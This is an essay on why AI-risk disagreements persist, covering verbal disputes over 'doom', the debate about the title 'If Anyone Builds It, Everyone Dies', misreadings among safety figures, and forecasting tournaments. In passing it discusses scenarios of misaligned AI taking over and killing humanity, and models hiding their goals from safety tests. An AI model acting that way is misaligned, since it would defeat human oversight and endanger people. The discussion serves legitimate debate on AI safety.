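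Philosophers have a method for finding out how much of a dispute is about words. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* begins with a story from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel, though they all agree on where the man and the squirrel went. He does if "going round" means passing to the north of the squirrel, then the east, the south and the west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

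Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some expression means. His test has three steps:

1. Ban the suspect word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word that the two sides still disagree about, and whose truth would help settle the original question.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If there is none, it was about the word, except in rare cases where the language has no other way of expressing the issue.

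Since 2008, rationalists have looked for hidden disagreements by banning the disputed term, a technique Yudkowsky named after the party game Taboo in *Taboo Your Words*. If you ask a group of futurists whether artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years, he wrote, at least half will say yes and congratulate themselves on their consensus. If they have to describe what they expect to see without using the term, they may find that they expect very different things. P(doom) can hide disagreement in the same way. If Dana and Evan both say 15%, they sound as if they agree, but Evan may mean extinction while Dana means takeover and puts extinction at only 5%.

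Banning the word "doom" shrinks some disagreements but not others. Yudkowsky and LeCun would still disagree about whether AI will kill most of the people alive when it arrives, so their dispute is about the world. For the reader who had badly underestimated Christiano's figure for an irreversibly ruined future, learning the real figure closed much of the apparent gap. About 40 points remained, so that dispute is only partly verbal.

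Chalmers adds that some verbal disputes still matter, because words such as "torture" and "terrorism" affect how people respond to what they describe. Two people could agree on the probability of every possible future and still have good reason to argue about whether to tell the public that everyone will die.

### The quarrel over a book title

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* started an argument on LessWrong in 2025. Raemon (2025) argued in *The title is reasonable* that many people who object to the title don't reject the book's thesis. The thesis is conditional, and "It" means an AI smart enough to defeat humanity, built with something like current techniques and understanding. So someone who expects researchers to learn how to predict an AI's behavior before anyone builds a superintelligence, or who expects a careful company to stop in time, isn't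 contradicting the book.

Suppose a critic gives the book's conditional claim a 95% chance of being true. The critic also thinks there is a 70% chance that researchers will understand AI far better by the time anyone builds superintelligence, and puts the risk of disaster at 20% in that case. The critic's overall chance of disaster, if superintelligence arrives, is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2, or about 43%. This critic accepts the thesis almost completely but would probably say the title isn't true.

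Raemon did accept some objections as real disagreements. One was that an AI might be slightly kind and give up little by letting people live. Another was that there might be no sharp line between AIs that can outthink humanity and AIs that can't, in which case people could keep making a takeover harder. Assuming someone builds "It", Raemon estimated a 60% chance that everyone would die and an 80% chance that the results would be unrecoverably catastrophic.

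Several well-known researchers answered that they did reject the thesis. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, objected to its confidence. He had not finished the book, but he had the impression that it defended a probability of death above 98%. He thought more than 20% was highly defensible and would support many of the same practical conclusions. He was not counting on a breakthrough in his own field, so Raemon's distinction did not apply to him. Raemon wanted him to name the step in the argument he rejected. Nanda replied that no single step was his true objection, because he thought the subject was too complex and the evidence too thin for anyone to be that sure.

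Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thought Raemon had made the thesis narrower than Yudkowsky and Soares intended. He compared the defense to a motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that everyone will die on the present course, barring a miracle or a long pause, and the modest one is that everyone would die if developers scaled roughly current methods directly into a superintelligence without understanding them better. Like MacAskill, Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to do a huge amount of research before anyone builds a superintelligence, and hopes that trustworthy ones could align their successors.

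He asked whether "anything like current understanding" would still apply after a million AIs, all somewhat smarter than humans, had each spent a hundred years on the problem. Another participant doubted that developers could get that much work out of AIs without slowing down a lot. Greenblatt roughly estimated that about one-fiftieth of that work would remove most of the risk. Raemon conceded that the essay's phrasing had been somewhat like a motte and bailey, and agreed that people can reasonably disagree about how much techniques and understanding would have to change.

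Raemon's reading would also make the thesis very hard to refute. According to a footnote to the essay, if humanity survives because researchers learned useful things, their understanding would no longer be anywhere near the current level. Nearly any success would then show that the thesis's condition had not held. Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt at Redwood, avoided the phrase. He said that a lot will have changed by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, and that these changes substantially reduce the risk of takeover, although it is "definitely not obvious" that they will be enough. That is a claim about the world, and Soares rejects it regardless of what the methods are called.

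In a hasty calculation that assumed no slowdown, Greenblatt estimated the chance of failure by the time developers hand safety research over to AIs. He put it at about 70% if companies direct their safety work as he expects, and at about 25% if they direct it ideally. He soon decided that part of the 70% estimate was too pessimistic. Readers who knew only that he called the title "literally wrong" might have guessed a much lower number.

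Greenblatt and Soares argued about the word "dies". Greenblatt put the chance that literally every human dies after an AI takeover at perhaps 30%. He estimated that sparing humanity would take at most about a billionth of a patient AI's resources, the equivalent of a tenth of a cent to someone with a million dollars. Soares replied that the AI would still need a reason to give up even that much, and nobody knows how to give it one. He added that he was willing to count more things as death, including an AI turning people into something as different from humans as dogs are from wolves, or selling digital copies of people to aliens.

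This exchange was an informal version of Chalmers's test. Greenblatt was willing to count horrifying changes and digital copies made without consent as death, so he and Soares no longer disagreed about the word. He still thought that some people would stay alive in the ordinary sense in most takeovers, and Soares thought this less likely. That disagreement was real, but Greenblatt didn't consider it very important because he thinks a takeover would destroy most of the future's value whether or not some people survive.

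Part of the quarrel was about whether the book's title is a warning or a forecast. The online supplement compares the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend about to swallow poison. Nobody treats the shout as a claim of certainty, or as a lie if a doctor saves the friend's life. In *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, Vermeulen argues that accounts such as Chalmers's miss some verbal disputes because they look at the meaning of the disputed sentence itself. On Vermeulen's account, a dispute is verbal when people mean different things by the same sentence. That fits readers who took the warning for a forecast, but it fits Nanda less well. The supplement also calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that a superintelligence kills everyone, and he disputes that degree of confidence.

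### Separating evidence from ignorance

Two people can also agree on the outcome, the deadline and the conditions, and still mean different things by the probability they give. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks a single probability hides how much an expert doesn't know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. A third of the visible sides have stars, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star. But the hidden sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the true probability could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6.

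In Lohn's terms, the 1/6 is the Belief, or the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 is the Plausibility, or one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The difference between them is ignorance. He proposes that experts on AI risk divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: confidence that a catastrophe will happen (C), confidence that it won't (N), and ignorance. The ordinary probability of a catastrophe is then C ÷ (C + N).

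He applies this to a study in which one group's estimate of existential catastrophe from AI was 25% and another's was 0.1%. The figures below, which he made up, show that both groups could have had the same Belief:

| | Confidence it will happen | Confidence it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | about 50% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | nearly 100% |

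If these were the real figures, the groups would agree about how strong the case for catastrophe is, but disagree about the case against it and about how much they know. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an outcome will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

The questions are easy to ask, and the answers could be informative. A 22% from Christiano, who says he has little idea how real the problem is, gives a government different information from a 22% based on long experience with similar systems. But nobody asked the two groups these questions, so Lohn's table shows only what is mathematically possible. He thinks the reasons they gave suggest different levels of Belief. The concerned group was impressed that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the skeptical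 group thought sweeping changes usually come slowly.

Combining several experts' answers is also difficult. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If the rest of each expert's confidence is ignorance, Lohn's method gives a combined Belief of 32%. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the result is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming.

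### A gap on one fixed question

The study in Lohn's example is also the best evidence that differing definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined the catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Dana's answers differ thirtyfold because she changes the outcome, the deadline and the condition. The institute held all three constant, but Lohn reports that the groups' median answers at the start of the project still differed by a factor of 250.

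The definition left out much of what worries people. One reader thought it covered only about a quarter of the AI takeover risk, because the economy would probably boom after a takeover and the AIs would probably keep some humans alive. Participants may also have ignored the exact definition and forecast the outcome they cared about. But even if every member of the concerned group had in mind an outcome four times as likely as the one the skeptics were judging, correcting for that would still leave a gap of more than sixtyfold.

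The institute also asked about a different outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median estimate rose to 1%, much higher than for the original catastrophe, while the concerned group's was 32%. The gap narrowed much further when the researchers asked about a wider range of harms over a thousand years, but the groups still differed by a factor of about thirty on a plain question about how many people will die this century.

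## What a failure of communication between advocates looks like

Two people can agree on what "doom" means, including the time frame and conditions, and still misunderstand each other's overall position. One may misjudge how worried the other is or what the other wants governments to do. Communication has failed when each side argues against views the other does not hold, and the dispute shrinks once someone corrects the misreading.

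A misunderstanding explains a disagreement only if correcting it shrinks the disagreement. People in long arguments misread each other constantly, and often it makes no difference. Suppose Ann believes that Ben opposes all regulation of AI, when in fact he wants governments to license the largest training runs. If Ann wants the same licenses, telling her this ends most of the quarrel. If she wants a worldwide halt, she will correct her description of Ben and still disagree with him.

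### How opponents come to misread each other

Inferential distance is the number of steps of reasoning that a speaker relies on and a listener doesn't share. Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that people routinely underestimate it. His explanation was that humans evolved in small bands whose members knew much the same things, so an explanation rarely needed more than a step or two. Someone who has thought about AI for years may offer one reason for a conclusion that rests on ten. The listener finds the conclusion bizarre and takes the speaker for a fanatic, while the speaker, who thinks the point is nearly obvious, assumes the listener isn't trying.

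Gary Marcus's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* misses a step in the book's argument. Marcus took one of the book's premises to be that any AI smarter than humans will inevitably seek to eliminate them, and he answered that existing AIs have shown no malice. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the book expects indifference rather than malice. The missing step, illustrated by the paper-clip example, is that almost any goal, pursued hard enough, leaves no room for humans. Marcus could still reject that step, but the absence of malice in existing AIs would not be enough to answer it. His other main objection, that humans might win the fight, doesn't depend on the misreading.

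A related mistake is the illusion of transparency, in which people overestimate how obvious their thoughts and intentions are to others. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a psychology graduate student at Stanford, measured a version of it by having some people tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while others tried to name the song. The tappers, who heard the melody in their heads as they tapped, predicted that listeners would name about half the songs. The listeners heard only the taps and named 3 songs out of 120, or 2.5%.

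Prose carries far more information than knocks on a table, so essayists are unlikely to be too optimistic by a factor of twenty. Tone is harder to get across than content, though. John Pressman, who also reviewed the book, called it "okay" and thought his review was nicer than most people had expected from him. Mowshowitz described Pressman's argument as deliberately hostile and esoteric. Pressman found that passage angrier than the rest of Mowshowitz's roundup and asked what he had done to cause offense. Mowshowitz answered that he had felt frustrated rather than angry, and that Pressman's review had read as angry to him. Pressman later summed up his verdict on the book as "kinda bad", but Mowshowitz had taken "okay" to mean something better than that.

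Pressman also said that people could simply ask him what he thinks, but do so far too rarely. Mowshowitz replied that his instinct was to avoid asking because he expected a long, painful exchange, although he was willing to try again. If that reaction is common, misreadings will tend to last, because each bad exchange makes people less willing to ask the questions that would clear them up.

A listener can also understand a sentence but treat it as a sign of which side the speaker is on, rather than as a report of what the speaker thinks. Rationalists discuss this in terms of "simulacrum levels". At the lowest level, "there's a lion across the river" means that there is a lion across the river, while at a higher level it means that the speaker belongs with the people who don't want to cross. Listeners need to be able to recognize both meanings, since people do say things to show loyalty. But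 a listener who has decided that a sentence only shows loyalty is hard to correct, because repeating the sentence looks like another show of loyalty.

Finally, advocates write for several audiences at once. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book for the general public, but many of its reviewers were specialists who wanted answers to specialist objections. The writer Aella, quoted in Mowshowitz's roundup, compared these reviewers to scientists who respond to a colleague's warning about an approaching asteroid by complaining that it is 20% slower than the colleague said. The comparison is fair to reviewers who share the book's main conclusion, but not to those who think the disaster it predicts probably won't happen.

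A message meant for one audience also reaches others. When Alexander was choosing AI projects to fund, he asked MIRI what it had that better-connected groups lacked. MIRI answered "moral clarity", he recounts in Astral Codex Ten. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill describes how such clarity can backfire. He had been urging someone who took AI takeover very seriously, and who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, to start giving. This failed because the potential donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, and was annoyed at having to hear about what they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was a big part of the reason. A MIRI supporter could answer that the donor had understood Yudkowsky correctly and disagreed with him. But the donor had missed that most of the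 field wants money for other things.

### Signs that communication has failed

The most useful check is to have each side summarize the other's view. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a demanding version, the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A socialist, for example, answers questions as if he were a libertarian, and he passes if libertarians can't tell his answers from their own. Rationalists call it the ITT and usually mean a looser test, in which your opponents only have to accept your summary of their view as fair.

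People are good authorities on what they believe but not on what their arguments require. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Jeffrey Ladish told Clara Collier that her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book did not pass their ideological Turing test. Collier stood by her claim that the book's argument needs a major jump in AI's abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares can say with authority that they don't assume such a jump, but that doesn't settle whether their conclusion follows without one. A critic can report what they say they assume, then argue separately that their conclusion requires more.

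Passing the test doesn't guarantee agreement either. Karnofsky and Soares still disagreed after revising their summary together, so misunderstanding is unlikely to have been the cause.

Opponents rarely go to that much trouble, so it helps to know some quicker signs:

- The person under attack replies "I don't think that" and makes no attempt to defend the view.
- The critic's interpretation works only if one sets aside something the other person plainly wrote.
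- Readers with no history in the argument take the text differently from the critic.
- The critic attributes a belief to a vaguely defined group and has trouble naming anyone in it who holds the belief.

None of these signs is conclusive. People sometimes disown a view because it has become embarrassing, and an outsider may miss a hint that any insider would catch. But any of them is enough reason to ask the other person a question before writing a rebuttal.

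### Bensinger's reply to MacAskill

Soon after the book came out in 2025, MacAskill posted a short, mostly negative review on X that drew more than 100,000 views. He found the arguments weaker than he had hoped. He also thought governments were extremely unlikely to adopt the book's proposal to outlaw the race to build more powerful AI, that it could do harm if they carried it out badly, and that it distracted people from more concrete technical and governance work. In the same review, he wrote, "I think the risk of misaligned AI takeover is enormously important."

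Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, answered with a long post that set out what he took MacAskill's position to be. He said it was only his best understanding. MacAskill later went through it point by point in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*:

| What Bensinger took MacAskill to think | MacAskill's answer |
|---|---|
| Governments should more or less sit back and let companies race | "I really don't think that!" |
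| Government monitoring of computing power is a bad idea | He disagrees, and wants society to have more options and levers |
| AI that does AI research won't speed progress up too much at first | He expects massive acceleration and calls it the key challenge, though his best guess is milder than some |
| The people who build superintelligence will use its power wisely | He expects humanity to ruin its future even if alignment goes fine |
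| The world should build superintelligence as fast as possible | He has written about the need to slow the period of fastest progress, but leans toward thinking that a speed-up now is mildly good |

Bensinger had used this reconstruction to conclude that MacAskill's plan carried at least a 10% chance of ruin, because he thought it would be hard to be more than 90% confident that all of these optimistic premises were true. He argued that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. MacAskill replied that he had been disputing the claim that ruin is overwhelmingly likely, not a 10% chance of it. Bensinger's argument could therefore be sound without contradicting MacAskill's position.

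Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was one of the first to suspect a mistake. He thought Bensinger had put too much weight on one badly worded paragraph about the ban. Taken literally, the paragraph implied that governments should not restrain AI companies at all. Habryka considered that view crazy and very unlikely to be MacAskill's. He thought MacAskill was more probably rejecting an immediate global ban enforced with crude tools, such as a rule against owning more than eight of the chips used to train AI. He still disliked much of the review and thought it dismissed the book's proposals too casually.

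Bensinger replied that he had relied on more than that paragraph. MacAskill had also stressed the period when AI labor could help with alignment, which sounded to Bensinger like a proposal to reach that period as soon as possible. MacAskill had also suggested that people might make deals with misaligned AIs. He had answered the worry that such deals might not work by saying that the right response was to make sure they could. Bensinger had expected him to say instead that perhaps nobody should build a misaligned superintelligence in that case.

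Shlegeris then questioned Bensinger in a private exchange, which Bensinger published. Shlegeris had thought the description of MacAskill's views was a ridiculous straw man, and had at first attributed it to some mixture of dishonesty and sloppy rhetoric. He now wondered whether Bensinger had honestly failed to see that MacAskill was worried about AI takeover and wanted to prevent it, including by regulation. Bensinger confirmed that he had missed this. He had read the review as written by someone who had a few worries but thought alignment was going great and the leading companies were sensible.

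When Shlegeris asked about the sentence that called the risk "enormously important", Bensinger said it hadn't stood out to him. He had read it mainly as a signal of which side MacAskill was on, and thought MacAskill was distancing himself from complete skeptics such as LeCun to give his criticism of the book more force. Bensinger added that the phrase might have been a polite way of calling a 1-in-10,000 risk one of society's more serious problems. He also still associated MacAskill with an earlier period when, as he remembered it, MacAskill was mostly unconcerned about near-term catastrophes. MacAskill disputes this, saying that even his first book on effective altruism treated preventing such catastrophes as a top cause.

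Bensinger blamed his error partly on knowing too little about MacAskill's other work and partly on MacAskill, who he thought had played down his own worries. He admitted he had been overconfident in his main guess, but didn't think guessing right would have been easy. He thought he should have described the tensions he saw in the review and asked MacAskill how he resolved them, rather than guessing at MacAskill's full position and attacking it.

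Shlegeris offered a different explanation, that people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine because of Y" as "my plan Y guarantees that this will be fine", even when Y is only a claim about the world. The passage about AI labor fits this well. MacAskill was forecasting a period he thought the book had skipped, and Bensinger heard a plan to race toward it. Shlegeris also thinks MIRI staff tend to respond to what they suspect a critic is signaling, when the critic may just be stating an objection.

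They disagreed about how much the review was at fault. Bensinger said MacAskill had been "unvirtuously cagey or spin-y" and could easily have prevented the misunderstanding. He expected most readers to come away thinking MacAskill was fairly relaxed about AI. Shlegeris disagreed, and had shown the texts to AI models, which rated Bensinger's summary inaccurate and unfair on the basis of the review alone. This counts against the idea that only people who knew MacAskill could have understood him, but it is weak evidence about how human readers took the review, and neither man reports having asked any. MacAskill said he had not meant to be evasive. He conceded that he had worded a sentence on policy poorly and had some sympathy with the complaint about his tone, since many readers wouldn't know his broader views. He was happy to say outright that it will be "extremely valuable to have the option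 to slow down" and that the current situation is crazy.

Bensinger's own grievance got less attention. He thought MacAskill had misrepresented MIRI in a dozen ways and that hardly anyone seemed interested. He had a good case on at least one point. MacAskill's review treated a sudden leap in AI's abilities as central to the book, but the book's main story contains no such leap.

The correction revealed a surprising amount of agreement about policy. Bensinger concluded that MacAskill seemed to share most of the views MIRI cares about most: that a slowdown or halt would be good in principle, that the companies are behaving irresponsibly, and that governments should get heavily involved and monitor computing power. He considered this agreement far more important than whether the risk was 20%, 50%, or higher. Someone who had read only the review and the first reply would have thought the two men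 disagreed on all of these points.

Shlegeris thought the book was partly responsible for hiding this agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares had centered it on their strongest claim, that superintelligence built on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, and a reviewer could reasonably respond to that claim. Bensinger agreed this was fair, but he wanted critics to emphasize the points of agreement much more, especially in front of an audience of 100,000.

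Much disagreement remained. MacAskill still saw no case for the view that only a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference. He favors pushing on many smaller measures at once, and he worries that the book will lead people to give up or to concentrate AI development in too few hands. In one reader's summary, the book calls for something big and hard because it would work, and MacAskill replies that this distracts people from smaller things. The reader asked him whether that was right, and why proposing an adequate plan to the public couldn't be one of the smaller things. MacAskill had already said he was unlikely to respond further.

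Shlegeris, who is more worried than MacAskill, explains his main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He thinks most of the effort should go into using the opportunities to reduce risk that arise before superintelligence. The agreement about policy also had limits. MIRI wants a halt, whereas MacAskill wants to be able to slow down later and mildly prefers to go faster now, partly because he thinks going faster would spread out the most dangerous period and alert society sooner.

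### The 2026 quarrel over Open Philanthropy and Anthropic

In the spring of 2026 Bensinger was again at the center of an argument about what other people believed, this time with more participants and worse tempers. Someone on X had asked him what effective altruists had done about AI risk that was bad. He answered that they had been an early source of money and staff for two of the leading AI companies, and that they tended to manage impressions when they should have been saying what they thought. He then attributed three beliefs to "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", meaning Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and people connected to Open Philanthropy, which had by then renamed itself Coefficient Giving:

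- AI will soon be vastly superhuman, but a good scientist worries only about risks that are already visible.
- Anyone who doubts that alignment will work has to prove it, while anyone who thinks governments can coordinate has to prove that.
- Worried people should play down their concerns so as to build up influence for later.

Alexander replied that none of this was true. Karnofsky had publicly put his p(doom) at 50% and said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development. Amodei had given a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly" and had wished for five or ten more years before very powerful AI arrives. Neither man called the situation hopeless without a pause, but Alexander said this was because they honestly disagreed with MIRI. He also accused MIRI of helping to start the AI race through careless hype and of trying to sabotage every safety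 strategy except its own.

Shlegeris thought both posts were badly confused about who believed what. He distinguished Anthropic's leaders from the researchers who had shaped Open Philanthropy's thinking on misalignment, such as Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and Carlsmith, none of whom still worked at Open Philanthropy. He thought the first belief was a reasonable sketch of the Anthropic leaders' position, and that it was somewhat fair to accuse the company of holding the second. He thought the third described neither group well. He estimated that Bensinger had spent fewer than forty hours talking with the Open Philanthropy researchers about any of this.

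Both men withdrew some of what they had said. Bensinger called his post "sloppy". He had written it as a quick follow-up comment in a longer discussion, then posted it separately. Readers of the separate post didn't see that he had earlier called effective altruism's effect on AI risk probably positive. He apologized for seeming to condemn everyone at Open Philanthropy, for blurring the current views of a few leaders with broader tendencies, and for working sarcastic criticisms into what looked like summaries. Alexander took back his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. He had heard several of MIRI's communications staff criticize effective altruists in a serious tone and had assumed the staff were speaking for MIRI.

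Habryka, who was much more sympathetic to Bensinger, thought Shlegeris was defending the wrong people. In his view, the three beliefs described Anthropic's leadership reasonably accurately, and his best guess was that they also described the current heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. He also argued that a critical summary doesn't always have to pass an ideological Turing test, because it may be meant to expose a contradiction that the people it describes would never state, though he thought the writer should normally say so. That is a reasonable defense of the method, but without the warning readers can't tell reporting from accusation. After the MacAskill exchange, Bensinger himself had recommended raising such contradictions with the other person as questions.

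Habryka and Shlegeris could not even agree on what Cotra had said. Habryka remembered her expressing milder versions of the first and third beliefs some years earlier. Shlegeris did not remember this, had ChatGPT search her writings, and concluded that it had found nothing. Habryka read the same output and thought it had found some things that were "kind of like that". He was about 75% confident that better evidence existed in writing, and offered to look for it if it mattered enough.

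Much of the remaining anger came from distrust. Alexander said he felt like a chump for cooperating while MIRI was "defecting", the game theory term for exploiting a partner's cooperation. Shlegeris thought the critics at MIRI sincerely believed that the other safety work they attacked was bad or its leaders corrupt, and that they spent little of their effort attacking it. Habryka called Alexander's reply "gaslighting" and wrote that he was seriously considering quitting the field. He alleged that Coefficient Giving had withdrawn money from people, and from his own organization, to punish them for speaking too openly, and that whenever anyone described such pressure, others denied it existed. Shlegeris thought it was a real shame that Habryka's organization had lost its funding, but he rejected this account of the funder's conduct.

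One reader used a simple game to explain how everyone could feel betrayed. Two players each name a share of a pie. If the shares add up to 100% or less, each player gets the share they named, and otherwise both get nothing. An even split is stable, but so is 35 to 65, since neither player can gain by changing only their own number. In the AI dispute, nobody has agreed on how to measure the pie, so each side can believe it took the smaller share and the other is being greedy. Another participant said he was constantly the target of the attacks Alexander described but never saw the behavior Bensinger described, though he assumed it existed. People who have suffered from only one kind of misconduct will naturally find the post that describes it much more convincing.

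The three men also explained Amodei's mild public language in different ways. Bensinger saw it as a harmful habit of reassurance. Alexander thought Amodei was trying to reach people who had been put off by MIRI, and also honestly disagreed with MIRI. Shlegeris thought Amodei sincerely put the chance of catastrophic misalignment below 5% and was badly wrong. Amodei could hold that view and still see a 25% chance of things going very badly, because the higher figure may include other disasters, such as a permanent dictatorship, a risk Alexander believed he took seriously. Public quotations can't show which explanation is right, because mild language is consistent with all three. Records of what Amodei says in private would be more informative.

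Correcting the misattributions did make one disagreement clearer. Bensinger explained that he was asking whether the typical statement from Anthropic's leaders, weighted by how prominently they made it, gave the public an adequate warning, not whether they had ever said anything alarming. Amodei had offered his 25% on stage when someone asked for a number, and few people outside the field would know what "really, really badly" meant. He had spoken to lawmakers of "the abstract and distant nature of long-term risks", although he expected extremely powerful AI within years. Alexander's quotations were genuine and showed that Anthropic's leaders hadn't been silent, but they didn't show that the public had been adequately warned. The two men were judging the same record by different standards of what a company owes the public when it builds something it considers dangerous.

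An adviser who briefs European policymakers on AI thought both sides exaggerated the importance of wording. The adviser estimated that about 2% of the officials they dealt with had heard enough about the risk to have an opinion, another 10% had mostly heard dismissals like LeCun's, and the remaining 88% had never discussed it. These are one person's impressions, but they suggest that Alexander and Bensinger were arguing about the effects of messages that most of the intended audience had not received.

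The arguing over names and quotations also hid how much the participants agreed about a pause. Alexander said that in theory he supported MIRI's fight for one, and Shlegeris was generally in favor of pauses. Bensinger conceded that his remark about governments being quick to ban things was too glib if taken to mean that banning superintelligence would be easy. He thought a ban would be hard but perhaps possible.

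Alexander and Habryka disagreed about how worried people should spend their time until a pause becomes possible. Alexander thought that if nobody concerned about safety had joined an AI company, Anthropic would not exist and the race would be between companies that barely work on alignment. Habryka thought the more than 200 such people who had joined Anthropic or tried to influence OpenAI from the inside could instead have drafted treaties, prepared material for Congress and explained the danger to every kind of audience. Another reader doubted that pursuing many strategies at once was safe, because solving the problems that companies and governments can easily see may remove the only reasons anyone had to delay, while the less visible problems remain.

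Correcting a misreading can change little when the disagreement is real, as an exchange late in the argument shows. Alexander had written that keeping safety-minded people out of the companies would have gained "a couple more years", and that those years would have been worthless. He thought that what matters is how alert the world is when the danger arrives, and that a slower race would have delayed the alertness as much as the danger. Habryka thought Alexander was talking about a short pause and called this a straw man, since MIRI wants governments to be able to stop AI development for many years. A reader pointed out that Alexander had meant the time gained if such people had refused to help speed up AI. Habryka agreed that he had misunderstood, but said he disagreed about as strongly with Alexander's actual claim.

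## What happened when opponents were made to argue at length

The Forecasting Research Institute ran two projects, in 2022 and 2023, that brought together people who disagreed about AI, gave them the same questions, and recorded how their answers changed. The quarrels of 2025 and 2026, by contrast, had no fixed question, and nobody recorded the participants' credences before and after.

The four explanations predict different results. If the sides misunderstand each other, each will summarize the other's case badly, and the disagreement will shrink as the summaries improve. If they mean different things by "doom", the disagreement will shrink to nothing once everyone answers the same precise question, or one broad enough to cover everything they fear. If they hold different models of the world, they will understand each other, go on disagreeing, and name different events that would change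 their minds. If bias and group loyalty sustain the disagreement, the opinions of people on their own side will sway them more than arguments do. The last two explanations are hard to tell apart, because people tend to trust the judgment of those who share their model.

### Double crux

Rationalists already had a procedure for such conversations, CFAR's double crux. Two people first state their disagreement precisely enough to know what each expects to see. Each then looks for cruxes, and if they find one that they share but disagree about, they argue about that instead. They repeat this until they reach something they can check.

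Suppose Ann wants AI companies to stop training larger models and Ben wants them to continue. Ann would change her mind if safety tests could reliably catch a model that hides its goals, and Ben would change his if they couldn't. They can then set aside the question of a halt and study how well the tests work.

The procedure works only if each person's view depends heavily on one claim, and many views about AI don't. Neel Nanda, for example, could not point to any one step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument as his reason for rejecting their confidence. Karnofsky and Soares did find a shared crux, about what alignment research requires of an AI, but had no way to settle it. The procedure also doesn't account for how likely an event is. An event that would transform someone's view is of little practical use as a crux if it will almost certainly never happen.

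### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June through October 2022. It included superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and experts on particular dangers. Participants worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues summarize the results for AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

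Since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, the tournament also asked people to predict one another's answers. Those who did this best gave much lower estimates of extinction from all causes than those who did it worst, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Among superforecasters, the most accurate fifth estimated 0.4% and the least accurate fifth 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

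The paper suggests that people with low estimates understood their opponents better. A simpler possibility is that people assume others think as they do. In a tournament where most answers were low, someone who gave 32% and made this assumption would predict others' answers badly, while someone with a typical estimate would predict them well without understanding anyone's arguments.

Readers of the results doubted that the two groups had engaged properly. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before, and he thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little for even a smart person to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, wasn't ready to argue with smart people who thought recent AI advances were hype, because he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten such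 people existed.

### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The institute designed its second project partly to answer these criticisms. It was an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together to test or explain their disagreement. It ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, with two groups of 11 people.

The skeptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested some of this group's members.

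The skeptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Karnofsky on why this could be humanity's most important century. Both groups then argued on an online forum, where moderators opened discussions on the main disagreements and stepped in when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarize each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls, each an hour long. Most of the skeptics also questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

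The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Soares guessed that he had spent close to 80 hours arguing with Christiano, though the skeptics' time also included reading and writing forecasts.

Everyone estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a million-year collapse:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
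|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

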